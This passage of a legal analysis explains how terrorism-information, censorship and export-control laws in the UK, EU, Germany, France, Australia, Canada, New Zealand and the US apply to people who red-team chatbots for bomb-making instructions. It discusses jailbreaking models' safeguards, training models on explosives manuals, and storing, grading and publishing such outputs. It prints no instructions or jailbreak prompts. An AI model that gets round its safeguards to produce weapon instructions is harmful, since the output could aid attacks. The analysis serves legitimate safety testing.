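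Grading is legally awkward because, once an expert confirms in writing that an answer would work, the tester holds good evidence of what the prosecution has to prove. The tester also gains little by showing that the same information was already online, because Parliament extended the offence to people who view documents on the internet.

The prosecution can use outside evidence to explain what a document means, for example to show that a list of symbols is a code. But it cannot use such evidence to argue that an innocuous document is covered because its owner meant to use it for terrorism, according to the judgment in the same case, listed as *K v Regina*. This protects testers whose prompts look alarming. If a tester poses as an attacker and the model replies with the number of a crisis helpline, the invented threat does not make the reply useful information.

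### Knowledge without purpose

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, settled the elements of the offence in *R v G; R v J* (2009). The prosecution must prove that the accused had control of a record containing information likely to give a terrorist practical assistance, knew they had it, and knew what kind of information it contained. The prosecution does not have to prove that the accused had a terrorist purpose.

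Automated testing complicates the question of knowledge. Suppose a tester runs a script overnight that sends 1,000 prompts to a model and saves every reply, and by morning has read none of them. The reasonable-excuse defence expressly covers someone who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained useful information. But the test is meant to find replies containing such information, and Tech Against Terrorism's results give anyone who runs a similar set of questions ample reason to expect some.

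Section 58 does not require proof of motive, so prosecutors also use it in cases that are not otherwise about terrorism. Axel Rudakubana murdered three children at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. The authorities did not classify the attack as terrorism, but Rudakubana was guilty under section 58 because he had an Al Qaeda training manual.

Charges over manuals are uncommon. By Hall's count, prosecutors in England and Wales brought terrorism-related cases against 86 people in 2024, and possession of a terrorist manual was the main offence for eight of them. But few people who are charged avoid conviction, and courts acquitted only two of the 86.

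The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison, up from ten before April 2019. A magistrates' court, which hears less serious cases, can impose up to six months.

#### How section 57 differs

Section 57 of the same Act does depend on purpose. It applies to a person who possesses an article in circumstances that reasonably suggest a purpose connected with committing, preparing or instigating terrorism. The jury must acquit if the accused establishes that there was no such purpose. An article can be a document or the computer on which someone uses a chatbot.

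A log full of first-person threats could raise the suspicion of a terrorist purpose that section 57 requires, and a dated test plan would rebut it. Under section 58, the same plan would help show that the tester had the instructions for testing, but the jury would also have to accept that testing was a reasonable excuse for having them.

### What counts as a reasonable excuse

Although section 58 uses the word "prove", section 118 only requires the accused to raise the issue of a reasonable excuse with some evidence. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt.

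The House of Lords gave the example of a man whom police stop with a terrorist manual on a disc in his pocket. He testifies that he found the disc on a train a few minutes earlier and was taking it to a police station. If this would be a reasonable excuse, the jury must acquit him unless the prosecution proves the story untrue.

For about a year, defendants had a broader defence because the Court of Appeal in *R v K* had treated any purpose other than helping terrorism as a reasonable excuse. Pa Monde Jobe, the "J" of *R v G; R v J*, tried to use this defence after police found him with military and Al Qaeda training manuals. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), he had pleaded guilty, withdrew the plea after *R v K*, and pleaded guilty again when the House of Lords overruled that part of the decision. He was sentenced to three years and nine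 months in prison.

The House of Lords objected that the Court of Appeal's interpretation gave the word "reasonable" no effect. Under that interpretation, a burglar who had the plans of the Home Secretary's security system so that he could steal jewellery would have a reasonable excuse, because his purpose was not terrorism. The other defendant, G, was a prisoner who said he had collected the information to annoy prison officers. The Lords held that neither this nor his mental illness could be a reasonable excuse.

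A judge can withdraw an excuse from the jury only if no reasonable jury could accept it. Otherwise, the jury decides on the facts. The Lords suggested that the jury might consider the defendant's age, background, associates and way of life, as well as how the defendant got the information and how long they kept it.

#### Purpose, authority and time

*R v AY* is the most useful case for testers because the Court of Appeal rejected the prosecution's argument that purpose should be irrelevant to the defence as well as to the offence. The court reasoned that people can hardly explain why they had a document without saying what they had it for. It gave the examples of a genuine research student, sponsored by the think tank Chatham House, who is writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare, and a bomb disposal expert who studies improvised devices to teach others how to neutralise them. A red-teamer who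 studies a model's bomb-making instructions so that the developer can block them resembles the expert fairly closely.

The court also refused to limit the defence to officially authorised use. It said that Parliament had not made authority a condition, though authority would be highly relevant if the accused were a soldier or police officer. Permission from an AI developer should likewise help show that the tester's work was genuine, but it carries less weight than an order from the state because a company has no public responsibility for deciding who may handle explosives manuals.

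An honest tester's defence can still fail, because the prosecution can accept that the accused is telling the truth and argue that the excuse was unreasonable. The court said that the more dangerous the information, the harder it will be to justify having it. In *R v AY*, the prosecution could have argued that nobody should circulate such methods further, whatever they hoped to achieve. A tester who has kept one copy on an encrypted drive can answer that argument better than one who has emailed the file to 12 colleagues.

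The defendant in *R v AY* said that he had abandoned his plans for the manuals before his arrest. The court noted that the jury might then have to consider whether he had a reasonable excuse for continuing to keep them. Similarly, a tester who has a reasonable excuse for possessing material during a three-month project may not have one for keeping a forgotten backup two years later.

Commercial use can also weaken an excuse. Terence Brown sold CD-ROMs of step-by-step instructions that anyone planning an attack could use. After his conviction in 2011, a prosecution lawyer stressed that he had "made money" from them (Crown Prosecution Service, *CPS statement following the conviction of Terence Brown*, 2011). A firm that tests models for developers is in a stronger position because its clients pay it to find faults. If it sold the model's answers as a dataset to anyone who asked, its business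 would look more like Brown's.

Jobe complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the defence was too vague, since different juries could disagree about what is reasonable. The court declared his application inadmissible, reasoning that the House of Lords had made it clear how a trial would proceed. The House of Lords did make this clear, but knowing the procedure is of limited help to a tester who needs to know before starting work whether a jury would accept the excuse.

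### Does red-teaming count as academic research?

Since the 2019 amendments, a person has a reasonable excuse if their conduct was for the purposes of academic research or of "carrying out work as a journalist". On the natural reading of these words, the jury does not have to decide separately whether the research was reasonable. The prosecution must instead show that the accused was not really doing research. The list is not exhaustive, so anyone outside it can still rely on the general defence of reasonable excuse.

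Section 58 does not define "academic research". The wording refers to the purpose of the conduct, not the person's job, which suggests that someone outside a university could qualify. But "academic" must exclude some research, or Parliament would not have needed the word.

A researcher at an AI laboratory who tests several models for a paper, writes down the method in advance and intends to submit the results to a conference seems to be doing academic research, even though a company pays for it. Most red-teaming in companies is quality control, such as checking whether next month's model will explain how to build a bomb, and the company may never publish the results. An employee doing this work should plan to rely on the general defence of reasonable excuse. The argument is strong, because the employer needs to find the fault before the public does, and the employee can produce a job description,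 a test plan and a manager's instructions.

A contractor's position depends on what the client will do with the results. An explosives expert who grades answers for a university's benchmark is probably acting for the purposes of academic research, even if the expert has never written a paper, but one who grades them for a developer's release decision probably is not. For the developer's work, the contract is useful evidence of purpose, particularly if it describes the material and sets a deletion date. It does not help justify copies that the contractor keeps for a portfolio or for the next client.

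An unpaid hobbyist who tests chatbots at home could in theory be doing academic research, as some good security research has come from people with no institution behind them, but this is harder to prove. No ethics committee has approved the work, no supervisor can confirm it, and the jury can consider the hobbyist's background and friends under the factors that the House of Lords listed. A written plan and a quick report to the developer would help. The hobbyist would find it very hard to explain keeping a folder of the most shocking answers after reporting the fault, or without reporting it at all.

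Journalists have a separate category, which would probably have covered CNN's staff if they had tested the ten chatbots in the UK. Whether the category would cover a campaigning organisation working with journalists is less clear. Government testers are not on the list either, but they can rely on the general words and their official authority. They may also be able to use the technology testing defence if the state has authorised them and that defence's list of offences includes section 58.

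### How section 58 applies to generative AI

*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) gives the fullest official account of how these offences apply to AI. In Hall's view, a private conversation between one person and a chatbot is mostly outside the terrorism laws, however inflammatory the prompts, because nobody else receives the text. He makes exceptions for conversations that amount to preparing an attack and for those that leave the user in possession of instructional material. Red-teaming that elicits explosives instructions is likely to fall within the second exception.

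Hall concludes that section 58 covers information obtained from generative AI, such as advice on attacking people on a bridge with a vehicle. This must be right, because the section covers information "of a kind likely to be useful", which describes the contents of a document and not its author.

#### Possessing a model

Hall also thinks a model itself can count as useful information if someone has specially adapted it to help plan attacks. He does not think it matters that the user would still have to ask it questions to get precise instructions. He compares the model to an electronic key that gives a terrorist access to other useful information. The House of Lords had said section 58 would cover such a key.

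He thinks it may be hard to prove that a user possesses the whole of an online model that runs on somebody else's computers. The offence of viewing material online would not cover every interaction with the model either, because that offence requires a document or record.

The difficulty largely disappears when a tester downloads an open-weight model. The next question is whether anyone has "specially adapted" it. A model without safeguards, like two of those in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, is probably still a general model, because it will answer questions about everything else as well as explosives. Hall does not think people are liable merely for developing a general model that others could misuse.

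The position changes if a red team trains a model on bomb-making manuals to find out how dangerous it could become. That model is much closer to what Hall describes, and the team may possess information useful to a terrorist before typing a prompt. The offence covers the manuals used for training in any case. Such a team needs a written excuse for the model as well as for its outputs.

#### Getting past the safeguards

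Hall discusses "jailbreaking", or getting round a model's safeguards, as conduct Parliament might criminalise. He thinks it is generally too remote from any attack to justify liability, unless someone does it specifically to make the model produce terrorism content. That exception, read literally, would cover a red-teamer's work. However, Hall does not identify an existing offence of jailbreaking. The tester's exposure under section 58 depends on what the model writes after the safeguards fail.

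Hall predicts that chatbots could lead to fewer prosecutions under section 58, because an attacker who can ask a chatbot has less reason to keep a manual. Testers have to keep logs, so they may hold more evidence of a section 58 offence than the attackers they imitate.

#### Learning from a machine

UK law also criminalises receiving training in terrorist methods with the intention of using it for terrorism, and a separate offence covers weapons training. Hall doubts that either applies to someone who learns from a general chatbot, because no other person has provided the training. He reaches a different conclusion if a person supplies a model specially adapted to train terrorists. Because a tester lacks the terrorist intention, this gap matters more for prosecuting attackers than for protecting researchers.

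Hall refers back to this analysis in his next report, published in April 2026, and records that the government has agreed to consider a new offence for people who create or spread chatbots specially trained to stir up racial hatred. This proposal is separate from the failed attempt to create an offence for unsafe chatbots. Rupert Jones succeeded Hall as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation in November 2026, and the reviewer's website announces a review of the offence of encouraging terrorism. Neither the proposed offence nor the review concerns the possession of instructions.

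### Passing the text on

A person can commit the section 58 offence without sharing anything. If a tester does share instructional material, offences in the Terrorism Act 2006 and the Serious Crime Act 2007 may also apply. Separate offences cover explosive substances themselves.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 Act, section 2 | Distributing a terrorist publication or giving people access to one | Intent to assist or encourage terrorism, or recklessness about doing so |
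| 2006 Act, section 5 | Any preparation for an act of terrorism | Intent to commit terrorism or help someone else to |
| 2006 Act, section 6 | Giving or receiving training in terrorist methods | For the trainee, intent to use it for terrorism; for the trainer, knowledge that a trainee has that intent |
| 2007 Act, section 44 | Doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime | Intent to encourage or assist that crime |
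| 2007 Act, section 45 | The same | Belief that the crime will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it |

An honest tester need only worry about recklessness and belief. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A tester who sends an answer privately to the developer's security team takes very little risk that it will help a terrorist. Posting the complete answer on a public website is riskier, and the tester knows that anyone can read it. British prosecutors could argue that the tester saw the danger and published anyway, without having to prove the intent or knowledge that section 842(p) requires.

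#### Encouraging or assisting a crime

Under the Serious Crime Act, a person can be guilty of encouraging or assisting a crime that never takes place. Someone who gives another person a chatbot in order to help them generate bomb-making instructions could therefore be guilty even if the chatbot never produces any.

Parliament recognised that section 45 could reach too far when combined with terrorism offences, many of which already apply long before an attack. It therefore excluded several offences under the 2006 Act, including those in the table. It did not exclude section 58, which Hall calls inconsistent. A person can be guilty of assisting someone else to possess a manual if they merely believe that the other person will possess it, even though this is two steps removed from any violence.

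Section 45 could affect a researcher who publishes a reliable method of making a popular chatbot explain bomb-making. The method contains no instructions, so publishing it may not engage section 58 directly. But it could help readers obtain instructions, and a prosecutor might argue that the researcher believed some readers would do so. Section 45 requires a belief that an offence will be committed, so suspecting that a reader might misuse the method is not enough.

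Sending a model's answer to an expert for grading carries much less risk. If the expert has a reasonable excuse for possessing the answer, the expert commits no section 58 offence that the tester could assist.

The 2007 Act also has a general defence for people who acted reasonably. The accused has to prove this defence, unlike the one in section 58, and the court has to consider their purpose and any authority they claim to have acted under. Giving the developer time to fix the fault before publishing would be good evidence of reasonableness. Hall warns that it is hard to predict how courts would apply the defence to people who help to produce content. He notes that prosecutors rarely use the scheme, and considers it so complicated that Parliament should replace it with something simpler.

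### The prosecutor's consent

Starting a prosecution under section 58 in England and Wales requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service. The offences in the 2006 Act have a similar requirement. In *R v G; R v J*, the House of Lords took this as a sign that Parliament did not want every breach prosecuted and expected prosecutors to weigh the public interest.

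The need for the Director's agreement is probably the most effective protection in practice for a tester who has behaved sensibly. The public would seem to gain little from convicting someone who found a dangerous fault and reported it. The requirement also prevents a developer who resents a critical report from bringing a private prosecution under section 58 without that agreement.

The Director of Public Prosecutions decides whether to consent to a prosecution only after an investigation, so the consent requirement does not prevent an arrest or the seizure of every computer in the tester's home. It also does not assure testers in advance that they won't be prosecuted. Jobe objected that the House of Lords should not rely on prosecutors' discretion to make up for a law that was too wide. This is a reasonable complaint for testers, who have to decide whether to start work before any prosecutor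 has considered the matter.

### When the company is guilty too

British courts traditionally convicted a company of a crime with a mental element only if its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In a large company this usually meant a board member. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the change to crimes in general. A company can now be guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Senior managers include people with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, whether or not they sit on the board.

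The head of safety at an AI laboratory could easily count as a senior manager, whose offence can make the company guilty too. If that person keeps an archive of bomb-making instructions with a reasonable excuse, they commit no offence and the company is not liable. If the excuse lapses because the project ended and nobody deleted the archive, both the manager and the company could be guilty. A junior red-teamer who takes files home does not make the company liable under this rule unless a senior manager is also guilty. Companies therefore have their own reason to decide who may approve explosives testing and who must confirm that the outputs have been deleted.

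A developer can also learn from a tester's report that its model writes bomb-making instructions. The Serious Crime Act treats a failure to carry out a legal duty as an act, so a prosecutor might argue that a developer who ignores the report is assisting the users who obtain those instructions. The closest Hall found to such a duty was a rule, from a case about a dropped cigarette, that people who create a danger must take steps to deal with it. No court has applied that rule to someone who makes a tool for producing text, and he thinks it "highly doubtful" that one would. The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties about terrorism content on online services, but not on the programmers who create the models.

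## Germany, France, Australia, Canada and New Zealand: bans, research exceptions and permits

Germany, France and Canada treat bomb-making instructions more like the United States does than the United Kingdom. They mainly punish people who pass instructions on, so a tester who only keeps a chatbot's answer on a laptop usually commits no offence. Australia also punishes collecting and possessing such documents, but its main offence excuses people who had no terrorist purpose. New Zealand is the strictest of the five because its courts can fine people for possessing a banned text even if they had no idea it was illegal.

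Only Germany and New Zealand let an official grant exemptions that a red team could try to use now. Neither country appears to have announced one for AI testing.

### The European minimum

*Directive (EU) 2017/541 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) lists terrorism offences that member states must include in their criminal law. It binds Germany and France, but not Ireland or Denmark. It sets only a minimum, so member states may go further.

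Article 7 covers people who provide instruction in making or using explosives. They must do so for the purpose of committing or contributing to a terrorist offence, and must know that the skills are meant for that purpose. Article 8 covers people who receive such instruction for the same purpose. Both offences can apply even if nobody carries out an attack.

The directive's recitals, which explain its aims, count online self-study as receiving training if the person actively seeks out the material and intends to use it for terrorism. Self-study needs no trainer, so the directive is easier to apply to chatbots than the UK's training offences are.

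Under the same recital, collecting materials for "legitimate purposes, such as academic or research purposes" does not count as receiving training for terrorism, which protects testers. The UK defence refers only to academic research, so the European wording fits a company's red team better. Under another recital, nothing in the directive should restrict the spread of information for scientific, academic or reporting purposes.

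Recitals help courts interpret a directive but do not give a tester a separate defence. The directive also lets courts infer a terrorist intention from the type of material and how often someone consulted it. A red-team log may record hundreds of requests about explosives over several weeks, so a tester in the EU needs a dated test plan as much as one in the UK does.

Member states must also be able to punish a company if one of its leaders commits an offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision allowed a subordinate to do so. The offence still requires someone to have a terrorist purpose, so this adds little risk for a company that tests its own model.

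### Germany

Section 40 of Germany's Weapons Act bans instructing others in making improvised explosive or incendiary devices, or urging them to make one. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, according to *Aufforderung und Anleitung zu Straftaten* (2022), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. The prosecution must prove that the accused acted intentionally, but not that they had a terrorist purpose. Attempting the offence is also a crime.

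The Bavarian Supreme Court issued the most helpful decision for testers in 1997. Someone had downloaded a manual that included instructions for incendiary devices and shared it with a limited group of users through an electronic mailbox. Two lower courts had considered this criminal, but the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that people who pass on a text give instruction only if they adopt its content as their own.

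Testers who send a chatbot's answer to its developer as proof of a fault do not adopt the answer as their own. An explosives expert who grades the answer needs to be more careful, because marking it wrong is assessment, but writing in the correct method is instruction. Graders in Germany should therefore score answers without correcting them. The 1997 decision is only one regional court's reading of an earlier Weapons Act, so testers cannot be sure that another court would follow it.

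German law also has a general defence of necessity, which can excuse an offence committed to avert a present danger to life or another protected interest. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste accept that it can apply to breaches of the Weapons Act. It would rarely help a red team, because it requires that the accused could not have averted the danger in another way, and a tester with time to write a plan could usually have asked for permission.

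#### Making instructions available

Two offences in the Criminal Code deal with instructions for serious crimes. Germany rewrote one of them, section 91, in the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2026), an act to implement the EU directive, which took effect on 2 April 2026. Section 91 now punishes two kinds of conduct with up to three years in prison or a fine:

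- promoting content that could serve as instructions for a terrorist offence, or making it available to another person, in circumstances likely to encourage others to commit such an offence;
- obtaining such content in order to commit a terrorist offence.

The first offence depends on the circumstances as well as the text. An answer that a tester emails to a developer's security team is unlikely to encourage anyone to commit terrorism, but the same answer posted in an extremist chat group could, even if the text contained no propaganda. Since April 2026 a failed attempt to make the content available has also been a crime, so a tester who tries to post it there could be liable even if a filter blocks the upload.

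Section 91(2), which the 2026 act left unchanged, excludes conduct that serves science, research, teaching, reporting or similar purposes, and conduct that serves exclusively to fulfil lawful professional or official duties. The second exception fills a gap in the UK's list, because an employee who tests a model before its release can rely on it without showing that the work is academic. But because the conduct must serve those duties exclusively, the exception would not protect an employee who sends the answers to a colleague for grading and then posts them online to impress other researchers, although the research exception might still apply.

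These exceptions apply only to promoting content or making it available. A tester accused of obtaining instructions does not need them, because that offence requires a plan to commit terrorism. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) interpreted an earlier version of that offence in November 2020. It held that a person can obtain an online text without downloading or saving it, but must take in its content. On that reading, a tester whose script saves 1,000 answers overnight has not obtained them before reading them.

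Section 130a covers instructions for murder, arson and other listed crimes. Anyone who distributes such content or makes it available to the public faces up to three years in prison or a fine. The basic offence requires content that is suitable as instructions and meant to make others more willing to commit the crime. A court judges this as a sensible reader would, so a publisher cannot escape liability with a disclaimer that such a reader would not take seriously.

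In a separate variant, the accused must personally aim to make others more willing to commit such a crime. The section also has an exception for science, research and teaching. A benchmark paper that publishes scores and redacted examples should be safe on either ground. Prosecutions are rare. The figures that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste quote add up to ten convictions between 2008 and 2019.

A more serious offence, section 89a, covers people who give or receive training in explosives as preparation for terrorism. It carries six months to ten years in prison. The accused must intend to commit the terrorist offence, or know or intend that the training will contribute to someone else's. That knowledge requirement resembles the one in paragraph (B) of the American offence, and an honest tester is equally unlikely to meet it.

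### France

France's main offence has fewer conditions than Germany's. Article 322-6-1 of the *Code pénal* punishes anyone who distributes, by any means, methods for making destructive devices from explosives or from ordinary household, industrial or agricultural products. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The article does not mention terrorism or any other violent purpose. French law generally requires intention for offences of this kind, but only the intention to distribute the methods, which a tester who emails them to a colleague has.

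The article does not cover possession, so a tester can obtain an answer and keep it without breaking this law. France has also struggled to punish people merely for reading. In 2017 its Constitutional Council twice struck down an offence of habitually visiting terrorist websites.

The offence also covers only methods that make it possible to build a device, so a chatbot's unworkable answer may fall outside it, unless an expert has confirmed in writing that it would work.

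#### Who counts as a professional

The article exempts distribution to "professionals" but does not define them. An explosives engineer who grades an answer almost certainly qualifies. The position of an AI developer's security team is less clear, because its members are computing professionals and may know nothing about explosives.

Read narrowly, the exemption covers only people who work with explosives. That fits the purpose of the law, which has to let manufacturers, demolition firms and the army exchange technical information. A tester could answer that the exemption's wording has no such limit, that French courts must interpret criminal laws strictly, and that the developer's team needs the report for its job. This is a good argument, but testers should not depend on it when they can report the fault without attaching the full instructions, or send the full answer only to an explosives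 specialist employed by the developer.

Academics have no research exception. The directive states that it should not restrict scientific information, but this does not determine how France applies its own, broader offence.

#### Online publication

The maximum penalty rises to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine if someone uses an electronic network to distribute the methods to an "undetermined public". Attaching complete answers to a paper on an open website would fit this description closely, whatever the paper's scientific value. For companies, French law multiplies the maximum fine by five, to €375,000.

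Restricting access can help if a research group checks every applicant and admits only explosives specialists, because it can then argue that it distributes the answers only to professionals. If anyone can register with an email address, the audience is still an undetermined public.

French law can also treat this offence as terrorism if it is intentionally connected with an undertaking that aims to seriously disturb public order through intimidation or terror. Good-faith research has no such connection, so the tester's main risk in France is the ordinary offence, which requires no proof of a link to terrorism. The EU's rules on removing terrorist content online may also affect the website that hosts the text.

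### Australia

Section 101.5 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it a crime to collect or make a document connected with preparing for, carrying out or assisting a terrorist act. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison for someone who knows of the connection and 10 years for someone who is reckless about it. Section 101.4 applies the same penalties to possessing a thing with such a connection. The prosecution does not have to identify a specific planned attack.

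Whether a red-team output has the necessary connection is debatable. A tester could argue that the document is connected only with a test. A prosecutor could reply that a workable plan for bombing a crowd is connected with assisting terrorism, whoever asked for it.

The tester should win even if the prosecutor is right about that, because both sections exclude people who did not intend to facilitate a terrorist act. As with the UK defence, the accused need only point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that they lacked that intent, which the prosecution must then disprove. But testers are better off in Australia than in the UK, because an Australian jury does not have to decide whether their purpose was a good enough reason for having the document.

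The Australian High Court's decision in *The Queen v Khazaal* (2012) shows what evidence a tester would need. A jury convicted Belal Khazaal under section 101.5 for compiling an online book about jihad, mostly from other people's writing. He relied on evidence that he had worked as a journalist and researcher. The High Court restored his conviction, holding that this evidence did not suggest a reasonable possibility that he had made this particular book for an innocent purpose. Because a job title may not be enough, a tester should be able to produce evidence about the file itself, such as a plan recording why the team created it.

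Under *Khazaal*, someone who compiles a document from other people's words still makes it. The same reasoning would apply to a document compiled from a chatbot's answers, so a tester probably could not use the model's having written the text as a defence.

#### Violent extremist material

Since January 2024, it has also been a crime in Australia to use the internet or a phone network to access, share or request "violent extremist material", or to possess material obtained that way, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offences begin at section 474.45A of the Criminal Code, which defines the material. The definition includes instructions for serious violence, but only if a reasonable person would think the material is meant to advance a political, religious or ideological cause and to help or encourage someone to commit violence for that cause.

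A chatbot's plain answer to a question about explosives may not meet this definition, because it advances no cause. But if a tester asks for a training manual in the style of a terrorist group, the answer may combine instructions with propaganda, and a reasonable person could think it was meant for recruits. The tester's purpose matters less, because the definition depends on how the material would appear to a reasonable person.

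The tester would then need the research defence. It covers conduct for scientific, medical, academic or historical research, provided the conduct is reasonable in the circumstances. The word "scientific" gives company researchers a better chance than the UK's "academic", particularly if they test a hypothesis and record their method. A routine check before a product release is harder to describe as science. Because the conduct must be reasonable, even a genuine researcher could lose the defence by circulating the material too widely.

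### Canada

Canada's Criminal Code has no direct equivalent of section 58. The clearest Canadian guidance on bomb-making instructions comes from *R v Hamilton* (2005), in which the Supreme Court considered when selling such information amounts to "counselling", or encouraging, a crime. Counselling can be an offence even if nobody commits the crime.

René Hamilton sent emails advertising a collection of "top secret" computer files and sold it to people who replied. The collection included bomb recipes, advice on burglary and a way to generate credit card numbers. Prosecutors charged him with counselling explosives offences, burglary and fraud. The trial judge acquitted him, finding that he wanted to make money and did not intend his customers to commit crimes. She also accepted that he had not read most of the files.

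The Supreme Court set out two requirements. The accused must first have deliberately encouraged or actively induced someone to commit a crime. Text that merely describes how to commit it is not enough. The accused must also have had one of two states of mind:

- an intention that the crime take place;
- awareness of an unjustified risk that it was likely to take place as a result of the encouragement.

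The court ordered a new trial on the fraud charge because the trial judge had confused Hamilton's motive with his intent. A seller can want money and also intend customers to use what they buy. The court upheld the acquittals on the explosives charges. Three of the nine judges dissented and would have upheld the fraud acquittal too.

This test favours red-teamers. A tester who reports bomb-making instructions to a developer encourages nobody to make a bomb, so the case fails on the first requirement. The same is true of most research papers. The tester's state of mind matters only if the text goes beyond description, for example if a researcher publishes a chatbot's answer that encourages readers to attack someone. Even then, the researcher could argue that quoting the answer to criticise it is different from encouraging readers to act on it.

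The second state of mind is broader than the American offence, which requires intent or knowledge, but a vague fear of misuse is not enough because the crime must have been likely. A researcher who posts complete instructions for a general audience can usually argue that an attack was possible but unlikely. That argument would be much less convincing if the researcher had posted them in a group whose members were discussing targets.

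Canada's terrorism offences also include counselling terrorism without naming a specific offence. These offences matter most to testers who deal directly with extremists. Neither the general law on counselling nor the Supreme Court's decision provides a research exception, because a researcher who encourages no crime does not need one. Canada has no permit for handling this kind of text.

### New Zealand

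New Zealand deals with dangerous instructions mainly through its censorship law, the Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993. The Act covers text files as well as films and books. It bans a publication as "objectionable" if the publication deals with matters such as crime or violence in a way that makes its availability likely to injure the public good. The censor must give particular weight to how far the publication promotes or encourages crime or terrorism.

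A bomb recipe is not automatically objectionable under this test, because the censor also considers the publication's scientific value, its intended readers and what they would use it for. A tester could argue that a chatbot's answer in a locked research archive is unlikely to injure anyone, but the tester has to make that judgement before the censor has seen the answer.

Possessing an objectionable publication is an offence even if the person did not know or suspect that it was objectionable, and an individual can be fined up to NZ$2,000. Section 58 is less strict because it can excuse such ignorance. The maximum penalty rises to ten years in prison if the person knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the publication is objectionable, and to 14 years for knowingly supplying it.

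An automated test could therefore break New Zealand law before anyone reads the results. Once the tester has read an answer and an expert has confirmed that it would work, the more serious offences could also apply. The Act protects police officers and other officials who need banned publications for their work, and people who hold one in good faith to pass it to someone entitled to have it. It has no general defence for independent research, so researchers have to ask the censor for an exemption.

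### Permits and official orders

Germany and New Zealand created their exemptions for purposes other than AI red-teaming, and a red team would have to persuade an official that the exemptions also cover AI outputs.

In Germany, the application would go to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). Section 40(4) of the Weapons Act allows the BKA to grant exceptions if the applicant's interests outweigh the public interest in enforcing the ban. Possible grounds include scientific and research purposes, provided there is no significant danger to public safety.

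The BKA has used the power for physical weapons. For example, it has allowed people to keep certain stun guns that lack a certification mark, according to Polizei Sachsen, the Saxony state police. It is less certain that the power covers instructions. Section 40(1) makes the ban on instruction part of the ban on handling prohibited weapons, which suggests that the BKA can lift both. But the examples of research in section 40(4) refer to weapons and ammunition, so the BKA could decide that it has no power to approve a text.

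A second route is an official order. Section 40(2) lifts the ban for people acting on behalf of a court or public authority, who can include contractors. If a German authority commissioned a red team to test a chatbot, the team would have a strong argument that the exception covered it. A contract with an AI company would not bring the team within the exception, because the company is not a public authority.

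Neither route would automatically protect the team under the Criminal Code, so the team would have to rely on the exceptions in sections 91 and 130a. Since the 1997 decision suggests that ordinary fault reporting is not instruction, a BKA exemption would be most useful to teams whose experts correct or complete a model's answers.

In New Zealand, the censor can allow a person to have an objectionable publication for purposes such as research or professional work. After the Christchurch mosque attacks in 2019, the Chief Censor banned the gunman's manifesto and said that journalists and researchers could apply for exemptions. This procedure suits research on a known document, but a red team cannot submit its document in advance because the model has not generated it yet.

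The team could ask for an exemption that covers a defined project, with limits on who sees the answers and how long the team keeps them. It is doubtful whether the censor could approve such a broad request. The team could instead apply after the test, but by then it would already possess the answers.

| Law | Act it punishes | Mental element | Exception a tester could use | Permit available now |
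|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, articles 7 and 8 | Giving or receiving instruction in explosives | Terrorist purpose; an instructor must also know what the skills are for | Recitals protect research and scientific information | None |
| Germany, Weapons Act section 40 | Instructing or urging others to make certain devices | Intent to instruct or urge | Work for a court or public authority | BKA exemption, though it may not cover text |
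| Germany, Criminal Code section 91 | Promoting instructions or making them available; obtaining them | Intent; for obtaining, a plan to commit terrorism | For promoting or making available: research, and lawful professional duties | None |
| Germany, Criminal Code section 130a | Spreading or publishing instructions for listed crimes | Intent; one variant requires an aim to encourage the crime | Science, research and teaching | None |
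| France, article 322-6-1 | Distributing methods for making destructive devices | Intent to distribute | Distribution to professionals | None |
| Australia, sections 101.4 and 101.5 | Possessing things, or collecting or making documents, connected with terrorism | Knowledge or recklessness about the connection | No intention to facilitate terrorism | None |
| Australia, offences from section 474.45A | Accessing, sharing or possessing violent extremist material | Recklessness about the nature of the material | Reasonable scientific, medical, academic or historical research | None |
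| Canada, counselling | Deliberately encouraging a crime | Intent, or awareness of an unjustified risk that the crime is likely | None needed if the tester encourages no crime | None |
| New Zealand, objectionable publications | Possessing or supplying a banned publication | None for basic possession; knowledge or reasonable cause to believe for the serious offences | Good-faith handover to someone entitled to have it | Censor's exemption, designed for known publications |

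## Export controls and explosives licences

Export controls restrict the transfer of military and other sensitive technology to foreigners, and they cover information as well as goods. A tester who complies with every criminal law described so far can still violate them by showing a model's answer to a foreign colleague. The controls depend mainly on what a text contains and who receives it, so an honest purpose helps a tester much less than it does under section 842(p).

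### How US law controls information

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses.

The ITAR control "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines as information required to design, make, assemble, operate or repair a defence article, including plans and instructions. The definition excludes scientific principles that schools and universities commonly teach. A chatbot's general account of why some compounds are unstable is therefore outside the ITAR, but working instructions for a listed munition may be covered. The EAR use the word "technology" for information needed to develop, produce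 or use an item they control.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives and devices covered | Listed military explosives, bombs, mines and other munitions | Listed explosives, charges and detonators with civilian uses |
| Showing a file to a foreign colleague in the US | An export to every country where the colleague holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency | An export to the country of the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
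| Who can use the research exclusion | US universities and colleges | Any researcher who meets the conditions |
| Maximum criminal penalty per violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | More than $1.2 million, or twice the value of the transaction if greater | $300,000 before annual increases for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if greater |

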